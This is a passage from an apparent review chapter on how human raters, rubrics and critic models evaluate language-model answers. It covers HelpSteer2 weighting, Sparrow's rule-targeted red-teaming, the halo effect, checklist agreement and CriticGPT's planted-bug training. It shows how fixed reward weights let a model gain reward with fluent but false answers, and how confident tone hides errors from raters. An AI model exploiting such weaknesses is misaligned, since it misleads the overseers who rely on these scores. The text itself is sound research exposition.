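A more serious problem is that two of the scales measure nearly the same thing. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.853 in the first dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that once almost every answer is coherent, whether an answer helps depends mostly on its factual accuracy. That is plausible, but the raters may also have formed one impression and entered it twice. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because the same person gave each answer all five scores.

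### How the weights can change the winner

Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the developer has to combine the aspects. For HelpSteer2, the reward model predicted all five scores and Wang and colleagues calculated:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose the weights that best separated the better answers from the worse ones on RewardBench. The weights therefore reflect the preferences built into that benchmark, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones.

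Suppose one answer about Apollo 11 reads smoothly but claims that Collins walked on the Moon, while another has its facts nearly right but jumps back and forth between the crew members. A small change in the weight for coherence reverses the result:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Total with coherence weighted 0.45 | Total with coherence weighted 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
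| Smooth, with a false sentence | 3 | 2 | 4 | **5.35** | 4.75 |
| More accurate, but disjointed | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5.25 | **4.95** |

With NVIDIA's weights, two points of coherence add 0.90 to the reward and one point of correctness adds only 0.80, so a language model could raise its reward by writing a more coherent but false answer. Two-point gaps in coherence would be rare in HelpSteer2, where most answers scored near the top. But with any fixed set of weights, gains in one aspect can outweigh losses in another, even if raters score each aspect perfectly.

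One way to avoid the problem is to train on helpfulness ratings alone and let raters weigh the aspects themselves. When Wang and colleagues tried this in the follow-up study, the reward model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 for one trained on all five aspects. The five-aspect model did slightly better on the hardest chat questions (85.5 against 84.2). At least on this benchmark, the other four scales added almost nothing to the overall helpfulness rating.

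### Why NVIDIA moved away from the scales

The same follow-up showed that a five-point scale misses some preferences between answers. After scoring both answers, raters chose between them on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. When the two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

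In 2025 NVIDIA dropped the five scales. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argued that a low correctness score doesn't show where the mistakes are, especially in an answer of several thousand words. Its raters wrote 2 to 10 sentences of comments on each answer. A companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), records one choice for each of 40,476 pairs of answers, with a reason of one or two sentences. It also uses more specialised raters, with relevant degrees for science questions and software experience for code. Agreement after filtering was 0.89, but this figure has the same weakness as the earlier ones.

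NVIDIA still made some use of separate qualities in *RLBFF*, where Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn the raters' written comments into yes/no judgments on named principles, such as "accuracy of information: yes". They preferred yes/no because raters differ over what separates a 3 from a 4, especially for a narrow quality such as conciseness. They also discarded the 13.8% of principles that an answer only partly met. Of about 1.2 million principles, they kept around 100,000 that had a close match in every other rater's comments on the same answer. This protects against one person's odd opinion, but it also discards a comment about an error that only one careful rater noticed.

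### One named rule at a time

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had collected yes/no judgments of this kind directly from people three years earlier. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a chatbot that could show raters web evidence for its factual answers. They split the goals "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening".

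Each rater saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies, because a chatbot can follow every rule and still be unhelpful. One reward model learned to predict whether a conversation broke a given rule, and others learned to predict the raters' preferences. Reinforcement learning then trained the chatbot using both kinds of reward model.

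In 2022 Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations, less often than the versions Glaese and colleagues compared it with. The figure depends on how skilfully people attacked the model, and the same people judged whether they had made it break the rule. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that raters did not always agree on whether a rule had been broken. The figure also leaves out any other rules the model broke. Newer models have long since replaced Sparrow's 70-billion-parameter model, so its violation rate is mainly of historical interest. The procedure is still useful because a rater who has only one rule to judge can't carry a verdict over from one rule to the next.

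### When one impression colours every score

Raters who are asked to score each aspect of an answer separately may still let one impression influence all the scores, which is known as the halo effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for this effect in raters recruited through Prolific.

Their first experiment supports asking about errors separately. One group of raters marked ten types of error as present or absent in 900 model and reference outputs, while another group gave each output an overall rating from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a developer with only overall ratings would see little sign of them.

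The same experiment also showed that separate questions don't fully separate raters' judgments. Hosking and colleagues told raters to judge each criterion on its own, and explained that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality. They included some outputs that the same model had written for a different request, which were irrelevant but should have been no less factual than its other outputs. Raters still marked these down for factual errors and self-contradiction, but not for repetition or refusal, which are easier to see. The halo effect therefore seems strongest where checking takes effort.

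In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers. Hidden instructions told the models to respond cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. Raters checked 1,500 outputs for errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 carefully themselves. The table leaves out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Outputs where raters reported a factual error | Outputs where the researchers found one |
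|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. Complexity had no comparable effect on what raters reported.

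The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers' subset comes to about 60 outputs per setting before refusals, so one more error would move their figures by nearly two percentage points. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Still, the gap between the two columns grows from about 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones, which is hard to explain by chance alone. Pay may have contributed to the low detection overall. Raters earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, which at the reported median of just over £13 an hour leaves less than three minutes for both. They were told to look facts up, but with so little time it is tempting to trust a confident tone instead.

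### Can raters keep the aspects apart?

Hosking and colleagues suggest giving precise instructions with several examples and selecting trained, motivated raters, but they didn't test either remedy. Raters agreed more under HelpSteer2's clearer guidelines, but because of the heavy filtering, we can't tell how much the guidelines contributed. Agreement also doesn't show whether raters judged each aspect separately, because two raters who share a first impression will agree on every aspect. The psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues had a shared rubric and expert training, but they still disagreed because they valued different things.

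Essay marking suggests that the halo effect isn't limited to quick crowd work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo with a statistic based on correlations between trait scores. On one set of essays, the two human raters had values of 0.36 and 0.47, while the language models that scored the same traits had a median of 0.19. On another set, the human values were 0.53 and 0.59, and the models' median was 0.37. The models showed less halo than the human raters on both sets, but replacing the raters with models would not remove it.

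There is more direct support for having raters score each criterion in a separate task. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024), crowd workers scored reviews and profiles either on all criteria together or on one criterion at a time. Scores varied significantly less across criteria when workers rated them together, as the halo effect would predict. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) also reports that scores for different criteria are less correlated when the tasks are separate. Neither result shows that separate scores are more accurate, since careless answers would also weaken the correlations.

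Separate tasks also require much more reading. HelpSteer2 needed an average of 3.41 raters per answer, so giving each of its five aspects to different people would take about 17 readings of every answer. Separate tasks would also do little to reduce the bias towards confident answers, because a person who judges only the facts still reads the assertive prose. To remove that influence, a developer would have to change what the rater reads, for instance by restating each claim in neutral words before anyone checks it.

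## Checklists and rubrics written for each task

A rubric written for a single prompt can list the facts the rater should look for, which the instructions for a fixed scale such as correctness can't do because they have to suit every prompt. A rater who wouldn't have noticed that the Apollo 11 answer leaves out Buzz Aldrin will probably notice if one of the criteria is "says that Aldrin walked on the Moon". When all the criteria count equally, people often call the rubric a checklist.

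### Who writes the criteria

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. For the harder half, a subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert checked them until both agreed that every question was clear and tested only one thing. For example, an instruction to write ten hotel reviews has eight questions, including whether each review is one sentence long and whether five of them are positive. Raters answer "yes" only if the output fully complies, so if even one review has two sentences, the answer to the question about length is "no".

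Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 of these criteria to grade the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. About 85% of them each applied to only one conversation, and the rest were shared between conversations. About 30% described content to avoid. The typical summary had 12 criteria, with a range of 2 to 48.

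Experts are expensive, so other projects have a language model write the criteria. In TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024), the model turns each prompt into a list of yes/no questions. *XIFBench* (2025) does the same with GPT-4o and has two people check the questions for 10% of the instructions. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and has Sabiá-4, a Brazilian language model, break the examiners' official answers into separate points. For a question about ATP in muscle contraction, the criteria were that the answer says ATP supplies energy, mentions the release of the cross-bridges between two proteins, and names the proteins. An answer that leaves out only the cross-bridges meets two of the three criteria and scores 6.67 out of 10.

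Graders need a rule for criteria with several parts. Under the HealthBench grading instructions, which *MEDIC* (2024) reproduces, an answer must meet every part of a criterion, but it doesn't have to include the examples in a list introduced by "such as". If a criterion asks for side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", an answer that mentions only cramps still passes.

### Scoring one answer

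Suppose an expert writes five criteria for the Apollo 11 question, one of them negative. The answer from the first section gives the right date, says Armstrong walked on the Moon first, and claims Collins followed him.

| Criterion | Points available | Rater's judgment | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the landing date as 20 July 1969 | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Says that Armstrong walked on the Moon | 2 | Yes | 2 |
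| Says that Aldrin walked on the Moon | 2 | No | 0 |
| Says that Collins stayed in orbit | 3 | No | 0 |
| Says that Collins walked on the Moon | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The usual formula divides the points received by the total of the positive points:

score = (3 + 2 − 4) / (3 + 2 + 2 + 3) = 1/10, or 10%

A one-line answer that gives only the date would score 3/10, or 30%. Without the negative criterion, the longer answer would beat it with 50%. With the penalty at −4, leaving out the crew scores better than making a false claim about them, but at −1 the longer answer would score 40% and win again. If the expert instead reworded the last criterion as "does not say that Collins walked on the Moon" and counted all five criteria equally, both answers would meet two and tie at 40%.

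Large penalties can push a score below zero, and scoring systems handle negative scores differently. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a software framework of the same name that raises any negative score to zero. HealthBench allows a single conversation to have a negative score and limits only the final average to between 0 and 100%, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). If one answer scores −30% and another 90%, the average is 30% under HealthBench's rule and 45% under Autorubric's.

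The averaging method also affects how much each task counts. Santos and colleagues score each exam question and then average the scores, so all questions count equally. Qin and colleagues pool the criteria from all instructions and report the share met. Their harder instructions have 6.3 criteria on average and the easier ones 2.7, so a hard instruction counts, on average, more than twice as much as an easy one.

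### Do rubrics help human raters?

The most direct evidence comes from InFoBench, for which Qin and colleagues had three experts in language processing judge five models' answers to 50 of the instructions. The experts first scored each answer from 1 to 5, then answered the yes/no questions. For every pair of models, the researchers determined which model each expert's judgments favoured, or whether the two tied. They then measured agreement between the experts with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

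| Instructions | Kappa with scores from 1 to 5 | Kappa with yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 easier ones | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| 25 harder ones | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All 50 | 0.284 | 0.532 |

This is a large improvement. Qin and colleagues say it is clearest for the harder instructions, but their figures show a bigger gain for the easier ones. The experts read and scored every answer before they reached the questions, an order the researchers chose so that the questions wouldn't influence the overall scores. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from reading the answers a second time. A better test would give the questions to one group of raters and the scale to another.

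Cook and colleagues also report that raters agreed more when they had a checklist, though agreement stayed low. It is encouraging that two separate studies found this effect, but both measured agreement, so neither shows that raters catch more errors with a checklist. Testing that would require answers with known faults, like the planted bugs in McAleese and colleagues' study, and a comparison group without the checklist.

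The InFoBench questions didn't make up for a lack of expertise. When Qin and colleagues gave them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the majority vote of three workers matched the experts' majority 90% of the time on the easier instructions but only 81% on the harder ones. The workers cost $187.50 and the experts $1,416, so a developer might accept the lower agreement for simple prompts.

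Other studies report how far people agree when they use a rubric, without a comparison group that lacks one. The levels vary widely:

| Study | What two people judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLUEX v2 | 200 judgments of exam answers, with criteria based on official answers | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| EUDAIMONIA | 90 responses, each checked for one named violation | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| HealthBench | 29,511 judgments of medical answers, with 34 shared criteria | about 78% | about 0.37 |

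*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour. The HealthBench figures come from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, a reanalysis by Borgohain and Mariathas (2026). The kappa is a rough estimate from their figures. Physicians judged criteria met 77% of the time, so chance agreement would be about 65%.

The BLUEX result comes from only 11 exam questions, and Sabiá-4 derived the criteria from answers that the examiners already considered complete. HealthBench had 186 physicians judge a much larger and messier set of conversations, but it tested agreement only on its 34 shared criteria. Most of its criteria apply to only one conversation each, and the test doesn't show whether physicians would agree more or less on those.

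### Rubrics for model judges

Some studies test checklists with language models, rather than people, as the judges. Cook and colleagues found that a model's judgments matched human preferences more often when it worked through a checklist than when it gave a score directly. In InfoBench, GPT-4, which has long been superseded, agreed with the experts' majority vote on 89% of yes/no judgments, compared with 84% for crowd workers, and cost $19.40.

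Model judges often agree with people almost as much as people agree with each other. On BLUEX v2, Sabiá-4 had a kappa of 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, compared with 0.82 between the two reviewers. In most of its errors, it passed an answer that people had failed. Sabiá-4 also wrote the criteria and was one of the 21 models tested, which Santos and colleagues acknowledge could bias the results. The model judge in *EUDAIMONIA* came closer to human agreement, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.76 for people.

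In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could replace human graders on 631 German students' answers that between two and five people had graded. For 91 of 103 criteria, they found at least one combination of model and prompt that could replace one of the human graders without lowering the group's agreement. But they had tried hundreds of combinations, and agreement held up in only 14.6% of all their tests. The models also succeeded more often on tasks where the human graders disagreed with each other. Developers who see a model described as "as reliable as a person" therefore need to know how closely the human graders agreed.

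### Which criteria people agree on

The human grades in the same study show how much agreement can vary within a single rubric. In one task, economics and social science students wrote about the arguments for and against personalised nudging to save energy. Up to three trained graders judged each answer:

| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | All graders gave the same judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Student made a serious attempt | 0.680 | 96% |
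| Refers to the problem described | 0.648 | 95% |
| Gives arguments both for and against | 0.404 | 62% |
| Number of arguments, from 0 to 4 | 0.311 | 17% |
| Coherence, from 0 to 3 | 0.302 | 17% |
| Contains coherent economic argument | 0.173 | 47% |
| Reaches a clear conclusion | 0.035 | 29% |

In one of the four economics tasks, graders agreed well on whether a student had tried, but barely better than chance on whether the student had reached a clear conclusion. One grader seems to have used a different standard for conclusions. Agreement on the conclusion criterion, measured by alpha, was between 0.32 and 0.54 in the other three tasks. Alpha for "refers to the problem" was 0.648 in the first task and about 0.24 in the others. How hard a criterion is to judge depends on the answers as well as its wording.

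Most criteria for the medical tasks were about whether the student had mentioned a specific item, such as a diagnosis or treatment. Alpha reached about 0.67, a common minimum for tentative conclusions, on 32 of the 72 medical measures but only 5 of the 31 economics ones. Those five were all either the check for a serious attempt or the total score, so no criterion on the content of the argument reached that level. Even criteria about specific items did not always produce high agreement. In one medical task, alpha for the treatment criteria ranged from 0.077 to 0.968.

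As with kappa for coherence in HelpSteer2, alpha can be low because nearly all the judgments are the same. In another task, the graders were unanimous on 93% of answers about whether the student had made a serious attempt, yet alpha was 0.147. Anyone choosing which criteria to rewrite should look at the raw percentage of agreement as well as alpha.

A criterion seems to be easy to judge when specific text can settle it. "Names Aldrin" leaves little room for argument, whereas "clear", "coherent" and "helpful" require the rater to decide how much is enough. Qin and colleagues give the example of an instruction that asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. One of the questions used to evaluate responses is whether the questionnaire is "helpful", and they concede that it is difficult to agree on this. Model judges have similar trouble. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models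 apply the same expert-written rubrics, the models disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15% of those that concerned depth or asked for a list of items.

Better wording may still not remove most of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that evaluative language in HealthBench criteria was linked to more disagreement among physicians, but explained only about 1% of it. A few unusually strict or lenient physicians weren't the main cause either, since leaving out the judgments of the seven most extreme ones lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation depended on the particular combination of answer and criterion, and physicians disagreed most often about answers of middling quality.

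One identified cause of disagreement was missing information in the prompt. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases in which the user's message lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty and 13.4% of cases in which medicine itself had no settled answer. This may be because physicians can agree that an answer should admit real uncertainty, but fill in a missing age or symptom in different ways. If so, adding the missing details to the prompt would help more than rewriting the criterion. It wouldn't solve the whole problem, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the rest is a real difference of opinion and how much is inconsistency.

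### Faults that no criterion covers

In the Apollo 11 example, an answer could falsely claim that the crew spent a month on the Moon and still earn all 10 points, because no criterion mentions the length of the stay. If the developer uses the score as a training reward, training will not discourage such claims.

Even careful rubrics can leave out accuracy. InFoBench tests whether an output follows the instruction but, as its limitations section acknowledges, not whether it is truthful or harmless. Ten hotel reviews in the right format would pass whatever they said about the hotel. *Does the Citation Matter?* had to drop 14 search summaries because their physician-written rubrics had no criteria on accuracy or completeness.

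Negative criteria help with mistakes that the writer can predict, such as confusing Collins with Aldrin, but nobody can list every false statement a model might make. Shared criteria, like the 34 in HealthBench, cover problems that recur across prompts. The developer could also add a general item such as "contains no other factual error" to cover the rest, but the rater would then have to check the whole answer without guidance, which is the task that raters were already failing. Rubrics are better for finding omissions, which span labels can't mark, while span labels are better for errors that nobody expected. Using both could help, though it would take more of the rater's time.

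### Exact scores from uncertain judgments

A score of 62.0% depends on weights that somebody chose and judgments that another rater might reverse. If physicians disagreed about every HealthBench criterion as often as they do about the shared ones, two of them would differ on nearly three criteria in a typical rubric of 12.

ResearcherBench, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, shows how much the judge can matter. It tests AI systems that search the literature and write reports, using 65 questions and 931 criteria written by experienced AI researchers, with weights from 1 to 3. Xu and colleagues had one model judge the reports, and Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the exercise with two newer ones:

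| System under test | Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 70.3% | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.3% | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 44.1% | 57.9% | 61.8% |

All three judges used the same criteria, but the score of OpenAI's system varied by 15 points between them and the top two systems changed places. All three put Grok3 last. It is reasonable to conclude that the rubric can separate a weak system from two stronger ones, but can't rank the stronger two. Rao and Callison-Burch's margins of error, about five points for each score, would have suggested the same, even though they don't include the effect of changing the judge.

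Adding up scores on the criteria can also hide disagreement about individual criteria, as averaging over clauses did for long summaries. In the nudging task, alpha for the total score was 0.653, higher than for all but one of the individual criteria. The hidden disagreement matters a great deal if a developer wants to know which criteria a model fails, though it may not matter for ranking answers.

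### Criteria that change as raters read

Anyone writing a rubric in advance has to say what a good answer needs before seeing the answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often can't do this. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool for developers who need automatic tests of a model's output. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several possible tests for each one, either as code or as instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the tests that best match those marks.

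Nine practitioners tried EvalGen on a task adapted from a real product. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Grading sometimes led them to refine a criterion, and some of them changed earlier grades to fit. This happened even when they had graded outputs before writing any criteria. Some criteria also depended on the particular outputs they saw. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs.

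That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people. The study was qualitative, so it shows that drift happens but not how much it changes the scores. The participants were also deciding what they themselves wanted, whereas a hired rater usually works from somebody else's list. A historian writing the Apollo 11 rubric would know that Collins stayed in orbit without reading any answers. The finding applies more clearly to qualities such as tone or conciseness, where people may not know their limits until they see an answer that exceeds them.

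A developer can respond by having people grade a trial batch, revising the rubric, and then leaving it unchanged for the main round. They also need to regrade the trial batch, because otherwise some scores follow the old rubric and some the new one. The rubric still goes out of date, because people refined its criteria on one model's outputs and the next model may fail in ways that nobody in the trial saw. Updating the rubric would catch the new faults, but the two models' scores would be comparable only if somebody regraded the older answers too.

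### Using disagreement to revise a checklist

Running a draft checklist past several models is an easy way to find items that need work. van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, tried this with 21 yes/no items for judging how well studies report a certain kind of statistical analysis. The checklist is for rating research papers, not model outputs, but its items have flaws that any rubric writer would recognise.

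The researchers had five language models apply the checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that experts had already rated. The models and the experts agreed fairly well on most items, but on the worst one they gave the same answer only about 10% of the time. The models' explanations showed why they disagreed. One item required a study to report the size of each group "for all models tested", meaning the statistical models that its authors had tried. The language models tended to answer "yes" if they found the figures for one or two of these, while the experts answered "no" unless the figures were complete. Another item required "information about the distribution" of the variables. The language models accepted basic descriptive statistics, but the experts wanted evidence that somebody had tested the distribution.

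After consulting eight experts, van der Kuil and colleagues revised the checklist according to four rules:

1. Replace vague terms with things a reader can observe. The item on distributions now gives examples of the tests that count.
2. Split questions that ask about two things at once. The item on group sizes became two, one about the final statistical model and one about all those tested.
3. Remove follow-up questions of the form "if so, then...".
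4. Ask only about information that the text can be expected to contain.

On the same studies, Fleiss' kappa among the five models and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.60. It was 0.60 and 0.61 on two new sets of studies, about school achievement and adolescent delinquency.

Part of this gain probably comes from removing hard items rather than from clearer wording. The researchers dropped four items, including the one with 10% agreement, which raises average agreement by itself. They also converted the old ratings of the original 38 studies where they could, instead of having experts rate the studies again with the new wording. With five models and one set of human ratings, kappa mostly reflects whether the models agree with each other. Each model's agreement with the human ratings is a better guide, and it rose for all five, from 0.52 to 0.73 for the best one, GPT-5 mini. The study didn't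 measure whether two people agree with each other more when they use the new checklist, so its value for human raters remains a reasonable guess.

The revision rules have side effects when a rubric produces a score. If all criteria count equally, splitting one into two doubles the weight of its subject unless the writer lowers the points for each half. Removing an item that causes disagreement may also remove something important. For example, it is fair to ask whether a study shows its results for every model it tested, even if language models answer that question badly. Before deleting an item like this, the developer should have two careful people answer it independently. If they agree, the item is sound and the models are misreading it.

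## How a model is trained to write critiques

A rubric covers only the faults its writer expected. A critic model reads the finished answer before it comments, so it can also point out faults that nobody expected. Training one is hard because its comments must identify real problems in terms a rater can check, and the people who supply the training data often miss those problems.

### What a critic model reads and writes

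The input is a question and an answer, and the output is a piece of text. CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues built from a model in OpenAI's GPT-4 family, quotes a passage from the answer, comments on it, and then moves on to the next passage. A critique of the Apollo 11 answer in this format might include:

> "Michael Collins followed him shortly afterwards."
>
> Collins stayed in orbit. Buzz Aldrin was the second person to walk on the Moon, and the answer doesn't mention him.

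Each comment is like a span label with a reason attached. In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted a Python function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the line with this check and warned that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A rater might not have thought of this, but can confirm it quickly by trying "/safedir2".

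### Learning from critiques that people wrote

CriticGPT's closest predecessor learned by imitation. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had models summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and trained the same models to judge the summaries. Three of the training tasks concerned critiques:

| Task | Input | Output | Training examples |
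|---|---|---|---|
| Critiqueability | Question and answer | Whether the answer has any flaw | 31,279 |
| Critique | Question and answer | A comment that names a flaw | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer and critique | Whether the critique is valid and useful | 41,724 |

The researchers collected the data in rounds. They first trained a model to write summaries and paid contractors to critique the summaries. Each critique had to cover a single problem and be as specific as possible, which ruled out comments like "This answer could be better". A model trained on these critiques then wrote 8 to 16 of its own for each new answer, and contractors judged which ones were helpful. If a contractor had no criticism of an answer, the researchers labeled the answer flawless, so the label was wrong whenever the contractor had missed an error.

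The critic needs all three tasks because, when asked for a critique, it always writes one, even if the answer is perfect. The critiqueability task gives a probability that the answer has a flaw, which a developer can use to decide whether to ask for a critique at all. The helpfulness task gives a similar score for each critique, so the developer can show raters the best ones first. One summary in the study used "principals" instead of "principles". A critique with the right correction got a helpfulness score of 0.73, while one that suggested adding an "l" got 0.13.

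Contractors still found the model's critiques helpful much less often than human ones. Saunders and colleagues also acknowledge that their model, which learned by imitating contractors' critiques, is unlikely to write one that no contractor would have written. It could still help an individual rater, since people miss different things and the model has learned from many of them, but it is unlikely to catch errors that all of them miss.

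### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A model might give the Apollo 11 answer a high probability of being flawed, yet write critiques that complain only about the phrase on films and songs. If the model has in some sense registered the false sentence, the rater gets no benefit from it. Saunders and colleagues call the difference between the two abilities the discrimination-critique gap, and they measured it by using each ability to choose between two answers to the same question:

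1. For discrimination, they chose the answer that the model thought less likely to have a flaw.
2. For critique, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the problem was, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious problem.

The gap is the quality of the first set of choices minus that of the second. In a made-up example, if the first set beats a randomly chosen answer 62% of the time and the second 57%, the gap is five percentage points.

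On summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. On artificial tasks with known answers, the gap was positive for logic puzzles but negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. It may have shrunk with scale on most of these tasks, but it grew on the reading questions. Overall, there was no clear sign that the gap was smaller for larger models.

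The measure is biased in both directions. A person throws out invalid critiques, but nobody corrects the model's estimate that an answer is flawed. This favours the critiques and probably explains the negative gaps. In the other direction, the model's estimate may rely on clues that aren't flaws, such as the style of a contractor who tends to write poor summaries. A positive gap therefore doesn't prove that the model detected a particular error and failed to mention it.

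McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's judgment is therefore not an upper limit on what a critic can put into words. The team left the gap between classifiers and critics for later work.

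More recent models usually give the right reason when they correctly call something faulty. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review modules of code that describe digital circuits. When a model correctly called a module buggy, its explanation named the actual defect 94% of the time, according to a check done mostly by other models. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but explained only 41% correctly. It also rejected 41% of the correct modules, so many of its right verdicts may have been lucky guesses rather than knowledge it failed to express.

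### Rewarding critics for finding planted bugs

Imitation teaches a critic to write what people write. With RLHF, people only have to recognise which critiques are better, so a critic can in principle learn to find problems that its trainers would have missed. CriticGPT's training worked as follows:

1. A contractor plants a bug in ChatGPT's code and describes it, just as for the test set in the first section.
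2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models and the fourth is the contractor's own description.
3. A reward model learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic on the reward model's scores, as in ordinary RLHF.

In the paper's illustration, the original code creates a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changes it so that all n entries refer to the same list, which means editing one changes the rest. The altered line looks reasonable and runs without an error.

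Contractors rate each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it points out the inserted bug, whether it misses any other clear and severe problem, and whether it contains at least one false problem or at least one nitpick, meaning a complaint too trivial to be useful. They also rate its concision and overall quality. Step 3 uses only the overall rating. The instructions tell contractors to favour accurate, complete and concise critiques without nitpicks, but each contractor decides how many false problems to accept for a caught bug, and the reward model has to learn this from the rankings. Contractors also tended to overrate their own descriptions.

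The paper's token counts imply that the training data covered about 7,300 answers with inserted bugs and 5,700 unmodified ones. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ordinary ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons. OpenAI says this was partly because CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer nitpicks and false problems. Steps 1 to 4 account for only part of this result, because CriticGPT also uses a search procedure when it writes critiques.

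### Why insert bugs?

A contractor who has just inserted a bug into an answer can see at once which critiques mention it. Without a known bug, judging a critique poses much the same problem as rating an answer. The critique may make an obscure claim the contractor can't verify, or miss a serious error the contractor hasn't noticed either. Many answers also have no severe error for a critic to find.

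The ratings support this reasoning. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it was complete or included a nonexistent problem. When they had a description of the bug, they also agreed more about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automatic tests run by GPT-4, but the team did not repeat these tests with people.

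The drawback is that the critic learns about the errors that contractors think to insert. CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Before the search step, its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones.

Inserted errors can be harder or easier to find than natural ones, depending on how they are made. The bugs inserted for CriticGPT were harder to find than the natural bugs that raters had caught, but automatic changes, such as swapping one operator for another, can be easier. On the same 42 circuit designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by language models (5.6%) and 9 of 504 automatic ones (1.8%). He suggests that a swapped operator is one visible mistake, while a model's own bug is in code written to look right.

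Models may be especially bad at detecting their own mistakes. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models could recover from errors that researchers inserted into their reasoning, but when their own reasoning went wrong, they corrected the final answer at most 1.9% of the time. The experiment tested self-correction, not critiques for raters, but it is another reason not to assume that a model that can handle inserted errors will do as well with natural ones.

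McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to insert the bugs, hoping for errors closer to natural ones. *SPC* (2025) does this for mathematics. One model turns a correct step into a wrong one, and another learns to find it. To confirm that the new step is wrong, a model finishes the solution several times from each version. *SPC* keeps the pair if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. This requires no human judgment, but it excludes subtle errors that the solving model sometimes recovers from.

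### Choosing how many problems to report

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also report more false problems, so a developer has to choose a balance between the two. Force Sampling Beam Search, the procedure CriticGPT uses to write critiques, lets the developer set that balance without retraining the model.

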